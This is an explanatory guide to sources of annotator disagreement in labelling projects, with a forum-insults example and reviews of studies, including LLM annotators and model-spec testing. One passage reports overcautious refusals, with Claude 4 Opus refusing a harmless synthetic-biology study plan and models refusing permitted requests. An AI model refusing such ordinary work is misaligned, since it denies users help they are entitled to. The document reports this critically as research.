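*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the most thorough use of discussion in a labelling project. After interviewing candidates, the researchers hired seven annotators through a staffing agency to label 11,973 comments from news sites for six qualities, including curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. They ran three 90-minute group training sessions and revised the definitions in response to the annotators' feedback. They then kept the definitions fixed and met each group weekly to go through difficult examples.

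They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Across five qualities, alpha averaged 0.248 higher than in an older dataset of similar size, labelled by a conventional crowd that had no exchange with the researchers. Alpha for curiosity was 0.63, compared with 0.19 in the older dataset.

We can't tell from this comparison what the discussions contributed, because the seven annotators also had interviews, training, hourly pay and better definitions. The comments may also have differed, since the researchers used a model to pick ones likely to show the qualities. This could affect alpha, which depends on how common a label is. The pilot studies suggest that the better definitions explain part of the difference. Among isolated crowd workers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities in the first pilot, and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after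 the researchers had refined the definitions.

The annotators also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to the comments. They saw weekly figures on their results, and one group got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour after working quickly with good agreement. None placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, so they may have shared blind spots about political comments. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha does not reflect the quality of the labels.

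Suppose 20 of the forum's comments contain the word "genius", half of them sarcastic and half sincere. Three annotators working alone each label 80% correctly and make different mistakes. Then they meet, and one of them confidently says that "genius" is always sarcastic on this forum. If the other two adopt this rule, all three will agree on every comment and get half of them wrong. Their three labels will also provide no more information than one, because they no longer come from separate judgments.

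Discussion on this scale is also expensive. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, which comes to about $18,000 for seven people at the starting wage, not counting bonuses or the researchers' time.

### Questions that steer the answer

Open questions can change labels even when nobody argues for a particular answer. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 annotators in the United States and Canada rate short posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers generated 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender, and chose them because people with different backgrounds would plausibly read them differently. Each annotator rated the ten posts on one topic.

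Before rating anything, 60 of the annotators read a short story about a public dispute on their topic, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. An AI system then asked about their connection to the topic in a chat of up to five turns and turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reread while they worked. The other 44 skipped these steps, and their introduction did not mention lived experience. Everyone had to write at least 50 words explaining each rating, so the study tests the combined effect of the story, chat and personal account, not the effect of asking for reasons.

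Annotators who went through the chat gave an average harm rating of 3.12, while the rest gave 2.78 (p = 0.029). Ratings also varied more in the chat group. Munir and colleagues measured the spread as entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone gives the same rating and about 2.32 if all five ratings are equally common. Entropy averaged 2.05 bits with the chat and 1.88 without it (p = 0.011).

The groups differed in topic mix as well as size, with 60% of the chat group rating the immigration posts, compared with 45% of the others. This could shift the average harm rating, but it is not the main explanation, because the chat group gave higher ratings to 25 of the 30 posts. A harder problem is that annotators who have just discussed their experience of prejudice may guess that the researchers want them to find prejudice in the posts. Munir and colleagues accept that this could explain the higher ratings,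 but treat the wider spread of ratings as evidence against it. The spread is weaker evidence than they suggest, since people who think the researchers want personal answers may well give more varied ones.

The study also can't establish which ratings were better, because the posts have no correct ratings. The chat may help the forum learn how comments affect people with different histories, but its questions also encourage annotators to apply something other than the forum's rule, which is a problem if the forum wants the rule applied. Sessions with the questions also took longer, with a median of 51 minutes versus 44.

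### Collecting and sorting comments

The forum can get most of the benefit of open feedback without letting it influence the labels. In a pilot of perhaps 50 comments, it could require a one-sentence explanation for every label, whichever label the annotator chose. In the main run, it could keep an optional feedback box on every comment but require reasons only on a random tenth. It should mark the labels from that tenth in the data in case they differ from the rest. It should also pay for the time spent writing, or annotators who explain their labels carefully will earn less per hour than those who write nothing.

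The forum should ask annotators for their reasons after they submit a label, and the question should not hint at an answer. "What in the comment or the instructions decided your answer?" is safer than "Why is this insulting?" If annotators will discuss disputed comments, the forum should store their independent labels first and keep both those and the labels they give after discussion.

Someone then has to sort what the annotators wrote into the five sources of disagreement.

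| An annotator writes | Likely source | Question for the person sorting |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, wrong button" | Slip | Does the annotator change the label on a second look? |
| "Could be a joke between friends" | Ambiguous item | Would the meaning stay open however clear the rule was? |
| "Do moderators count as members?" | Unclear instruction | Would one more sentence in the rule settle it? |
| "It's an insult and a criticism" | Missing category | Is the annotator sure of the meaning but unable to record it? |
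| "Blunt, but I wouldn't call it an insult" | Differing values | Do annotators read the comment the same way and still differ? |

Comments such as "I don't know this word" need their own category, because those items should go to a different annotator. Two people should sort the comments independently, since many will fit more than one category.

Annotators could do some of the sorting themselves by ticking a cause, as workers did in Schaekermann and colleagues' study. But first impressions are unreliable. In the "lived in" task, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% still blamed it after discussion. So the sorted comments only suggest a cause, which the forum can check against the labels.

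### Answering questions

If one annotator asks whether moderators count as members and gets a private reply, that annotator will be following a different rule from everyone else. The forum can avoid this in four steps:

1. Collect questions in one place and answer them at set times, such as between batches.
2. Write each answer as a general rule. "Members include moderators" helps with every similar comment, while "Label the clowns comment an insult" settles only one.
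3. Add the answer to the instructions with a date, and have every annotator read it before the next batch.
4. Find the earlier comments that the answer affects, and ask the annotators to label them again.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, did something similar with 25 people labelling techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues. After the first 30 texts, the researchers held a session to answer questions. They didn't use any text as an example, to avoid swaying particular judgments, and they published their answers.

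At the end of the project, the annotators labelled their first 30 texts again. Experts marked 2.29 techniques per text, up from 2.06, while non-experts marked 2.51, down from 2.68. By then everyone had labelled about 174 other texts, so practice may explain the changes better than the session does. For the forum, this is a reason to repeat some early comments even if nobody has asked a question, because annotators' standards can drift anyway.

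Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers already compare interpretations on their own online forums, which requesters don't control. If requesters answered questions quickly and publicly, workers would have less reason to settle the rule among themselves.

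## Finding unclear instructions and missing categories in disagreement

Annotators' comments suggest why they disagreed, but most disputed items have no comment. The labels provide a second kind of evidence. Two people who read a rule differently will keep disagreeing about the same kind of item, whereas slips can happen on any item. The forum can look for such patterns in five steps:

1. Count which labels annotators confuse with which.
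2. Check whether the same annotators take the same side each time.
3. Compare batches over time.
4. Read the disputed items in groups and note what each group has in common.
5. Confirm the suspected cause with annotators' comments, or by having them label some items again.

Suppose six annotators, A to F, label the same 200 comments in a pilot. The comments are in random order and are split into four batches of 50. The annotators can answer "insult", "criticism", "neither" or "unsure". They all give the same answer on 140 comments and differ on the other 60.

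### Which labels and which annotators

Six annotators form 15 pairs. If three choose "insult" and three choose "criticism", nine of those pairs disagree. At first the forum has only the totals in the last row below, and it can fill in the other rows after reading the comments.

| Disputed comments | Insult / criticism | Insult / neither | Criticism / neither | Unsure / any label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
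| 28 about public figures | 248 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 that quote someone else's insult | 34 | 68 | 34 | 85 |
| 9 on which only F differs | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 others | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| All 60 | 298 | 129 | 50 | 85 |

Confusion between "insult" and "criticism" makes up 53% of the 562 disagreeing pairs, so the forum should examine that distinction first. Counting pairs gives less weight to problems with a single annotator, because one annotator who disagrees with five others adds only five pairs.

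Disagreement in real projects can be just as concentrated in one pair of labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three annotators labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They confused "negative" with "neutral" in 1,448 pairs of labels, and "positive" with "neutral", the next most common confusion, in 420. The researchers attribute this to the indirect and ironic phrasing of Setswana political talk. But their guidelines, as summarised in the paper, call explicit evaluation "negative" and factual statements about bad events "neutral", with no rule for implied evaluation. The tweets may be ambiguous, the instruction may be unclear, or both, and a count of confused labels can't show which.

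The next step is to see who disagrees with whom. On 28 of the forum's comments, A, B and C nearly always choose "insult" while D, E and F choose "criticism". Any two people in the same group agree on at least 26 of the 28, and any two in different groups agree on at most two. If everyone had chosen between the two labels at random, each pair would have agreed on about 14. On 17 other comments, two people choose "insult", two "neither", one "criticism" and one "unsure", but who gives each answer changes from comment to comment.

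This check needs several annotators who label the same items. With only three, it is hard to tell whether one of them read a rule differently or was careless. The check also fails when each worker in a large crowd labels only a few items. In that case, a requester can test whether new annotators disagree on the same items as the old ones.

Li, Good and Su (2015), in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, compared expert and crowd judgments of 60 sentences from medical abstracts. Experts had judged whether each sentence linked a particular drug to a particular disease, and ten workers who had passed a quiz then judged each sentence again. On the 20 sentences where all three experts had agreed, the workers' leading answer always matched the experts' and had 92% support on average, with more weight given to workers who did better on test questions.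 On the 40 where only two experts had agreed, average support for the leading answer fell to 50%. Since the workers also disagreed more on these sentences, the experts' disagreement probably didn't come only from individual experts. But both groups chose from the same four answers, so the disagreement could come from the sentences or from the way the task defined those answers.

### Changes over time

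An unclear rule causes disagreement from the start. In the pilot, disagreement about public figures and quoted insults is about as common in the first batch as in the fourth. In contrast, eight of the nine comments on which only F differs are in the last batch, which suggests that F was getting tired.

The Setswana project had both kinds of disagreement. Throughout the project, annotators confused "negative" and "neutral" more often than any other pair of labels. Agreement also fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth. The researchers regard the lasting confusion as information worth keeping and the decline as a process fault caused by fatigue and poor scheduling.

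The distinction is useful, but the paper gives two accounts of the decline. In one passage, it says that confusion between "negative" and "neutral" increased in later batches, while confusion involving the rarest labels stayed negligible. In another, it attributes the decline to growing confusion across all pairs of labels, a pattern that would be consistent with fatigue. If the increase was mostly between "negative" and "neutral", the annotators may instead have increasingly disagreed about where to draw the line between them. The guidelines never settled this, and rest alone would not fix it.

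Agreement was also much higher when all three annotators labelled a tweet within the same minute (0.98) than when they labelled it more than a day apart (0.65). The researchers conclude that annotators should work on a batch at the same time. That may help, but people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and talking. The later batches also had the longest gaps, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gaps from that of fatigue.

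### Reading the disputed items

When the moderators read the 28 comments that divide the two groups, they find that all are about public figures, as in "The transport minister is a clown." The 17 comments with scattered answers all quote someone else's insult, for example "Dave called me a waste of oxygen. Can a moderator help?"

Researchers should also check how often annotators agreed on comments of the same kind. Suppose a pilot includes 31 comments about public figures, and annotators disagree on 28 of them (90%), compared with 32 of the other 169 comments (19%). Suppose they also disagree on 17 of the 19 comments that quote an insult. These rates would show that both features are associated with disagreement.

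The six remaining comments have no obvious connection, and the moderators should not invent one. If 30% of all comments share a feature, at least four of six randomly chosen comments will have it about 7% of the time. Someone who checks 20 such unrelated features therefore has about a 77% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain the group.

It would also be circular to call items ambiguous because people disagreed about them, and then explain the disagreement by the ambiguity. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous sentence pairs were roughly nine times as likely to get a wrong label, but they derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of annotations, so the figure gives little independent evidence about what caused the wrong labels.

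Reading individual items can reveal quite different causes behind similar numbers. Li and colleagues examined sentences on which the workers' top answer differed from the experts'. In one, a combination of two drugs appeared to be linked to blood clots, and the guidelines did not explain how to judge each drug separately. In another, the highlighting marked "cyclooxygenase", an enzyme, as the drug, although the sentence was about drugs that inhibit it. More than 80% of the workers' weighted votes still went to one answer, so the workers agreed strongly because of a mistake in preparing the item. In a third, the experts seem to have been wrong.

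Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Different Tastes of Entities*, sorted samples of disagreements about named entities (the names of people, places, organisations and other things). The English disagreements are between a 2003 dataset and a 2023 correction, the Danish ones between revisions by two teams, and the Bavarian ones between two people who independently labelled the same new texts.

| Cause | English (200 disagreements) | Danish (118) | Bavarian (64) |
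|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Annotator error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |

The 2023 labels follow changed rules, which, for instance, treat "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" as an organisation. The English figure therefore does not mean that unclear rules usually cause 80% of disagreement, but it is a real example of two groups consistently applying different rules, which is also the pattern in the forum's 28 comments.

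Whether a label counts as an error depends on the guideline, so the Bavarian figure doesn't show that those annotators were careless either. When the supermarket chain Edeka appeared as a destination, one annotator tagged it as a place and the other as an organisation. Peng and colleagues counted this as an error under the Bavarian guideline, but in English they would have counted it as a difference between guidelines. The sorting was also uncertain. One linguist handled each language, and when two people sorted the same 50 English cases, their kappa was 0.62. They found it hardest to decide whether a text lacked context or the annotator lacked knowledge.

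Annotators sometimes give different labels because they are answering about different things. In the ToxiREX project, Schouten and colleagues had annotators choose the main toxic implication of a Reddit comment and then answer several questions about it. One comment accused Turkey's president of abandoning secularism and wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded a claim about harm to Muslim Turks, another a claim about the president's behaviour, and the third a claim about his government's behaviour. The researchers accepted all three. Since annotators who chose different implications would naturally answer the later questions differently too, the researchers left out disagreements that merely followed from an earlier one.

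The researchers reviewed 47 comments that annotators had agreed contained a toxic implication. Annotators had answered every question about the implication identically on only 4% of these comments, which rose to 43% after the researchers allowed for errors and compatible answers. The causes of disagreement varied by question. When annotators judged whether a claim was positive, neutral or negative, errors explained the differences on 21% of comments and compatible answers explained almost none. When they judged the time the claim referred to, errors explained 4% and compatible answers 34%. Rewriting the definitions of past and future would have done little to reduce disagreement about time, because the main limitation was that annotators could record only one implication per comment.

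### Confirming the cause

The forum now has a suspected cause for 54 of its 60 disputed comments, and it can test each one.

For the comments about public figures, it asks each annotator separately whether the instructions cover people outside the forum. A, B and C think an attack on anyone is an insult. D, E and F think only attacks on members count, so they chose "criticism" as the nearest label for harsh words about a politician. (Both definitions mention only members, so "neither" would have been the literal answer.) Different values are unlikely to be the cause, because all six chose "insult" whenever a comment called a member a clown. The annotators disagree about whom the rule protects, which suggests that the instruction is unclear.

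The forum has the annotators label the 17 comments with quoted insults again two weeks later, mixed with others. They change 41 of their 102 answers, compared with 6 of 168 for comments about public figures. One annotator writes, "The insult is right there, but it isn't the author's." This fits a missing category, since no label distinguishes reporting an insult from making one. Adding such a label might settle these comments, but so might an instruction to judge only the author's own words.

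F also relabels the nine comments and changes eight from "neither" to "insult". The ninth contains "numpty", a word F doesn't know. The forum can correct the eight slips without changing the instructions. Without this check, it might have mistaken one tired person's slips for a sign of unclear instructions and added a paragraph to clarify them.

The same reasoning gives an expected pattern for each source of disagreement, along with cases in which the pattern misleads.

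| Source | Expected pattern | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One person differs from the rest, often late in a session, and changes the label on a second look | The lone annotator is the only one who knows that members use "gardener" as an insult |
| Ambiguous item | Sides change from item to item, and the items share no feature that a rule could address | Everyone guesses the same meaning, so there is no disagreement |
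| Unclear instruction | The same people take the same sides on one kind of item, from the first batch | Everyone happens to misread the rule in the same way |
| Missing category | Answers to one kind of item scatter, and people contradict their own earlier answers | Everyone puts threats under "neither" |
| Differing values | The same people are stricter on many kinds of item, though they understand the items and the rule alike | The borderline items are all about one topic, so the split looks like an unclear rule |

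Disagreement on a single item can also have more than one source. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, points out that annotators from different groups may interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. Their labels would then split consistently by group, even though the rule was clear.

### One gap in the guidelines, several patterns

Research on sentence inference shows that these patterns are only tendencies. In this task, annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied 450 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. They identified ten sources of disagreement in three classes, and a pair could have several sources. Of the 508 instances they recorded, 347 involved uncertain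 meaning, 102 involved gaps in the guidelines and 59 involved annotators' habits.

The researchers trace all three of the following examples to gaps in the guidelines, yet the answers look completely different.

| What the guidelines left open | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to judge a question, such as "What is the place of virtue?" after "Where is art?" | 1 | 59 | 40 |
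| Whether two sentences about a prime minister mean the same person | 24 | 45 | 31 |
| Which moment the second sentence refers to | 90 | 8 | 2 |

The answers about the two questions split two ways, as expected. Those for the prime minister example scatter over all three labels, as if a category were missing. Its first sentence describes Nur Jahan's father as prime minister, and its second describes her husband that way. The sentences contradict each other if they mean the same officeholder, but not if the two men served at different times. Nothing supports "follows", and the 24 people who chose it may have been misled by how similar the sentences are. If so, the scatter comes from both a gap in the guidelines and the annotators' habit of judging by similarity.

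In the last example, the first sentence states that certain people can't restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued. The second sentence leaves out "after it is issued", so it follows from the first only if it refers to the same moment. Ninety annotators seem to have assumed that it does, so the item looks clear and the few other labels look like mistakes. A project that read only its disputed items would miss this ambiguity.

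Even a genuine split can have two explanations. In one pair, Sir James nods after someone calls an idea absurd, and annotators had to decide whether it follows that he finds it absurd. Sixty-three thought so and 35 chose neither. Perhaps they all thought he probably agreed, and differed only in how likely that had to be for the conclusion to follow. When annotators disagree about which moment a sentence refers to, each may instead be quite certain of their own reading. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest telling these cases apart by asking annotators for explanations or letting them choose several labels.

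The researchers inferred the sources of disagreement from the sentences and did not ask the annotators. One researcher developed the categories, and a second then applied them with fairly good agreement (an alpha of 0.69).

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) builds on these categories and argues that ambiguity in the sentences deserves special attention because it does not depend on the annotators or their instructions. Jayaweera and Dorr see gaps in guidelines as flaws that clearer instructions can usually fix, and they concede that no established method separates ambiguity from the other causes. The boundary between ambiguity and guideline gaps is less firm than their argument requires, because an instruction such as "choose 'follows' if it is very likely true" would probably settle many cases like Sir James's nod without making the sentences any clearer.

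### What the rarity of five-way disagreement shows

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, argue from the pattern of disagreement that unclear guidelines were not its main cause. They created seven labelling tasks with 1,500 items each, such as sorting payment records by type of purchase. Ten annotators first tried about 50 items per task and asked questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each item. According to the paper, all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The researchers argue that this kind of "random divergence" would have been much more common if unclear guidelines had been the main cause.

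An unclear instruction usually splits annotators between a few readings rather than making them answer at random. Suppose half of all annotators think the forum's rule covers public figures and half don't. If five of them label "The transport minister is a clown," they will split three to two in 62.5% of cases, split four to one in 31%, and all agree in 6%. They will never give five different labels, because each of the two readings leads to one label. Five-way disagreement would also be absent if the rule were clear, so its absence doesn't show whether the rule is clear.

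Three of the seven tasks had only two or three labels, so an item could not receive five different answers. The paper's table still lists a rate of 1.1% for one of these tasks, apparently because the rate includes every item without a leading label, such as one whose answers split two, two and one.

The low figure rules out widespread guessing in the tasks with many labels. One task had 15 labels, and if the five annotators for each item had chosen at random, they would all have picked different labels on 47% of items. Unclear instructions are more likely to affect items where the most popular label got only two or three of the five votes. These made up 10% to 53% of items, depending on the task.

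In one of Ke and colleagues' examples, annotators split over how to classify a payment to the "Leisure Tea House". The guidelines placed drinks under "Food & Dining", and leisure venues such as bars and card rooms under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators chose the first label and two chose the second. The researchers attribute this to the inherent ambiguity of a business that fits both categories. But a sentence in the guidelines about which label takes priority would settle it, so the disagreement comes at least partly from an unclear instruction. It would help to know whether the two annotators who chose "Culture & Leisure" did the same for other tea houses.

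The round of questions and revisions is better evidence that the guidelines were clear, but it can't have caught every problem. If a problem affects 1% of items, a trial of 50 items will contain no example of it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

### Disagreement among models about written rules

The rules AI companies write for how their models should behave can also contain conflicts and gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for these problems by finding requests on which models disagree. They had models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs.

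Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of these scores was the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then tested whether disagreement pointed to problems in the rules. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was ambiguous.

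| 1,000 requests sampled from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests that divide all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests that divide the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in very different ways and none of the responses passes, the rules may forbid every possible response. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found requests where helping would break a safety principle and refusing would break the principle of assuming good intentions. They also found gaps in the rules where every response passed. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make firearms. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered none, but the judges had no rule for preferring the more helpful responses.

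The judges disagreed much as annotators do when a rule is unclear. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42. For example, they disagreed about whether an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a warning that it was not professional financial advice. The researchers read the disputed cases and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights.

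Disagreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which cases to read, but it doesn't prove that a rule is at fault. About 95% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models still had at least one answer that passed. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers wanted different behaviour. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, and the researchers blame the model's overcautious safety filter, which has nothing to do with unclear wording.

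Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The rules require models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, so the researchers count the refusals as violations, though they acknowledge that the rules also require factual accuracy. A search for disagreement would have missed this conflict between the two requirements. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models on software tasks, also treats agreement between models as weak evidence because the models share training data. It did find a faulty code translation when a second model disagreed with the first.

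The forum could have several language models label its 200 comments before it pays anyone. If the models disagree on how to label comments about the transport minister, the moderators can clarify the rule early. But their disagreement would not show how many members hold each reading, and even if the models agree about quoted insults, people may not. Models also can't replace members when a disagreement is about values, because the forum needs to know what its own members find insulting.

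## Revising the instructions and label set, and testing the revision

The forum's pilot revealed two problems. Half of the annotators thought the rule protected public figures, and no label fitted a comment that quoted someone else's insult. The moderators have to decide what they want in each case, because counting the annotators' votes would only show which reading is more popular. Suppose they decide that the rule protects only people on the forum, and that they want to see quoted insults because the person quoting one may need help.

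| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | "An insult attacks a member." | "An insult attacks a member. Members include moderators but not public figures. Choose 'neither' for attacks on public figures, such as 'The transport minister is a clown.'" |
| Quoted insults | Labels: insult, criticism, neither, unsure | Labels: insult, criticism, quoted insult, neither, unsure. "Choose 'quoted insult' if the comment repeats someone else's insult, as in 'Dave called me a waste of oxygen. Can a moderator help?'" |

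Annotators then have to relabel the earlier comments of both kinds.

### Adding, splitting and merging categories

A new label is worth adding if the forum gets enough of those comments and its moderators will treat them differently. Quoted insults made up 19 of the 200 pilot comments, and a moderator would follow up the original insult instead of suspending the person who reported it. If the moderators planned to ignore such comments, one sentence in the instructions would be enough. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used an instruction like this in *Annotation Sensitivity* when they collected labels for hate speech and offensive language. They told annotators that a tweet discussing someone else's hate speech is not itself hate speech, and gave a complaint about a racist team name as the example. Annotators could still label that tweet offensive.

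A label is worth splitting when it covers items that need different treatment, as "neither" does when it includes both threats and remarks about the weather. Splitting a label late takes a lot of work because annotators have to review every comment that has it, whereas software can merge two labels in seconds. A forum that may need a distinction later should therefore have annotators record it from the start, provided they can make it reliably.

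Merging two labels makes sense when annotators keep confusing them and the difference doesn't matter for how the labels will be used. Merging can never lower percent agreement, because two people who chose the same label still agree afterwards, so a rise in agreement doesn't show that merging was a good decision. In the pilot, merging "insult" and "criticism" would have removed 298 of the 562 disagreeing pairs, but it would also have made the labels useless for software that has to tell the two apart.

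Some disagreements should remain in the labels. If annotators differ over "You clearly haven't thought about this" only because their values differ, the moderators could add "Bluntness is not an insult" to the instructions, and the next group would probably agree with each other. That may be reasonable, since a rule needs a limit somewhere, but it changes the policy as well as clarifying it. Adding the sentence would be a mistake if the forum were surveying its members' opinions.

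*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes measuring the source of a group's uncertainty about each case before choosing a remedy. More context may not help people who are certain but disagree, and discussion can fail when people lack context.

### Finding gaps before the labelling starts

The new wording will have gaps too. *In Search of Ambiguity* describes a three-stage method for finding them early. Annotators first search for examples whose label is unclear from the instructions, and give each one a short descriptive tag. The task's author then chooses the right label for the most useful examples. Finally, the author's decisions go into the instructions, and annotators label the actual data.

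The researchers tried the first stage on Mechanical Turk with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker submitted a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", a term for small breeds that the researchers had not known. Another submitted a photo of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Of the 15 workers who could see earlier examples, 14 submitted a valid example, compared with 9 of the 15 who worked alone. But the researchers judged only five examples from the first group and four from the second to be useful, so seeing earlier examples seems mainly to have helped workers understand the task.

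For the last stage, the researchers created six tasks by giving each of three questions two possible meanings. For example, someone asking about dogs might want only dogs, or might also want wolves and foxes because the labels will train a machine to avoid animals. Nine workers judged each image under each of five sets of instructions.

| Added to the instructions | Accuracy, average of six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes count as dogs |
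|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Tags for the ambiguous images | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous images and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% |

"Accuracy" here means matching the meaning the researchers chose for the task, so the improvement is more than a rise in agreement. Relying on agreement could have misled them, because even a majority of nine workers was wrong in two of the six tasks with random examples. Workers in those tasks gave the intended answer for only about 42% of the ambiguous images.

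Workers also applied the examples to similar cases. In the task with wolves and foxes, an example showing that robot dogs don't count raised accuracy on stuffed toys from 22% to at least 89%, although no example covered stuffed toys. Wolves and foxes remained harder, probably because workers also had to recognise the animals. On a mix of other ambiguous images that no example covered, accuracy fell slightly, from 82% to 76% with images and 80% with tags. The researchers used 40 images and chose them to include many ambiguous ones, so the examples would probably help less on an ordinary collection.

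The forum could ask its annotators to suggest comments, real or invented, that the new wording doesn't settle. One annotator might suggest "Our councillor, who posts here as RoadFan, is a clown", and another "Dave called you a waste of oxygen, and he was right". The moderators could label both "insult" and add them to the instructions. They should tag the first "public figure who is also a member" and the second "quotes an insult and agrees with it", since tags worked at least as well as images in most of the experiment's tasks.

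### Deciding after the labels are in

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue that comprehensive guidelines are often too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out poor workers doesn't help when the guidelines are the problem. In their system, *Revolt*, workers label items without detailed guidelines and explain their labels where they disagree. They then read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into groups. The person requesting the labels gives each group a label at the end, instead of deciding in advance how to treat such items.

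On the forum, comments that quote insults would form one group, and the moderators could label them all at once. If they changed their minds a year later, they could change the group's label without hiring anyone.

In experiments on image labelling, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary crowd labelling. Suppose three ordinary labels for a comment cost 3 cents in total, and explaining and sorting adds 12 cents for each disputed comment. If 30% of comments are disputed, the average cost rises to 6.6 cents per comment. Revolt would save the forum money only if the forum would otherwise have to relabel everything at least twice.

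*In Search of Ambiguity* reports that Chang and colleagues found that asking for explanations alone did not make workers more accurate. The author's decision therefore seems essential. It also gives every item in a group the same label, so agreement after that point is automatic and is not evidence of quality. The main risk is a badly formed group. If workers group comments that report an insult with comments that endorse one, a single decision will mislabel some of them.

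### Refining guidelines for language models

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, automated the revision of guidelines for language models. Their models marked the names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts, following guidelines written for people. Each round had four steps:

1. A model labels ten documents that experts have already labelled.
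2. Software groups the differences by the model's label and the experts' label, and selects the largest group.
3. The model compares those errors with cases it got right, and writes one general rule with an exception.
4. The model inserts the rule into the guidelines and labels the documents again.

The process stops when a new version no longer helps or the results are good enough. In one run, GPT-5 missed seven mentions of general disease classes, including "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in a list of a family's conditions. A new rule about such lists reduced the misses to one, but it also led GPT-5 to mark "copper accumulation" as a disease class, which the experts had not.

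Kim and colleagues tested the final guidelines with three models on three datasets, using 100 other documents from each dataset. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's marks that are correct with the share of the experts' marks that the model finds. Giving a model the original guidelines instead of a short prompt raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27, and refining the guidelines added a further 0.008 to 0.054. Refinement raised F1 in all nine comparisons, but only four of the gains were statistically significant, and only one, for GPT-5 on the BioRED dataset, would remain significant after a strict correction for running nine tests.

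These are gains in agreement with labels that experts had fixed beforehand, on documents not used in the refinement process. This makes them better evidence of improvement than a rise in agreement between models would be, though they can't show that the experts' conventions are the best ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten documents may be too few, because so small a sample can miss common problems.

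To copy the method, the forum's moderators would first have to label some comments themselves. Without those labels, the process could only increase agreement among the models.

### When agreement comes from changing the rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make judgments under ambiguous AI rules more consistent, with no correct labels to aim for. They borrowed two methods from the legal system: telling judges how to interpret a rule, and rewriting the rule. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and had language models judge whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied.

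The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, the measure of spread that Munir and colleagues used for harm ratings. If a share *p* of the judges says that an answer complies, it is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With only two verdicts, the maximum is 1, for an even split. If 11 of 12 judges agree, entropy is about 0.41.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of five models differed from the rest on more than half of the conversations. He and colleagues then gave all the models the same method of interpretation for the five most disputed rules, choosing from 12 methods adapted from legal practice. For example, a "narrow" reading keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a "broad" one follows the rule's purpose. The broad reading reduced average entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For a rule about preferring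 human control, it left entropy about the same (0.66 against 0.64), while another method reduced it to 0.43.

Allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it can't. If 11 methods lead to "complies" and one leads to "does not comply", keeping only that one and one of the other 11 raises entropy from 0.41 to 1.

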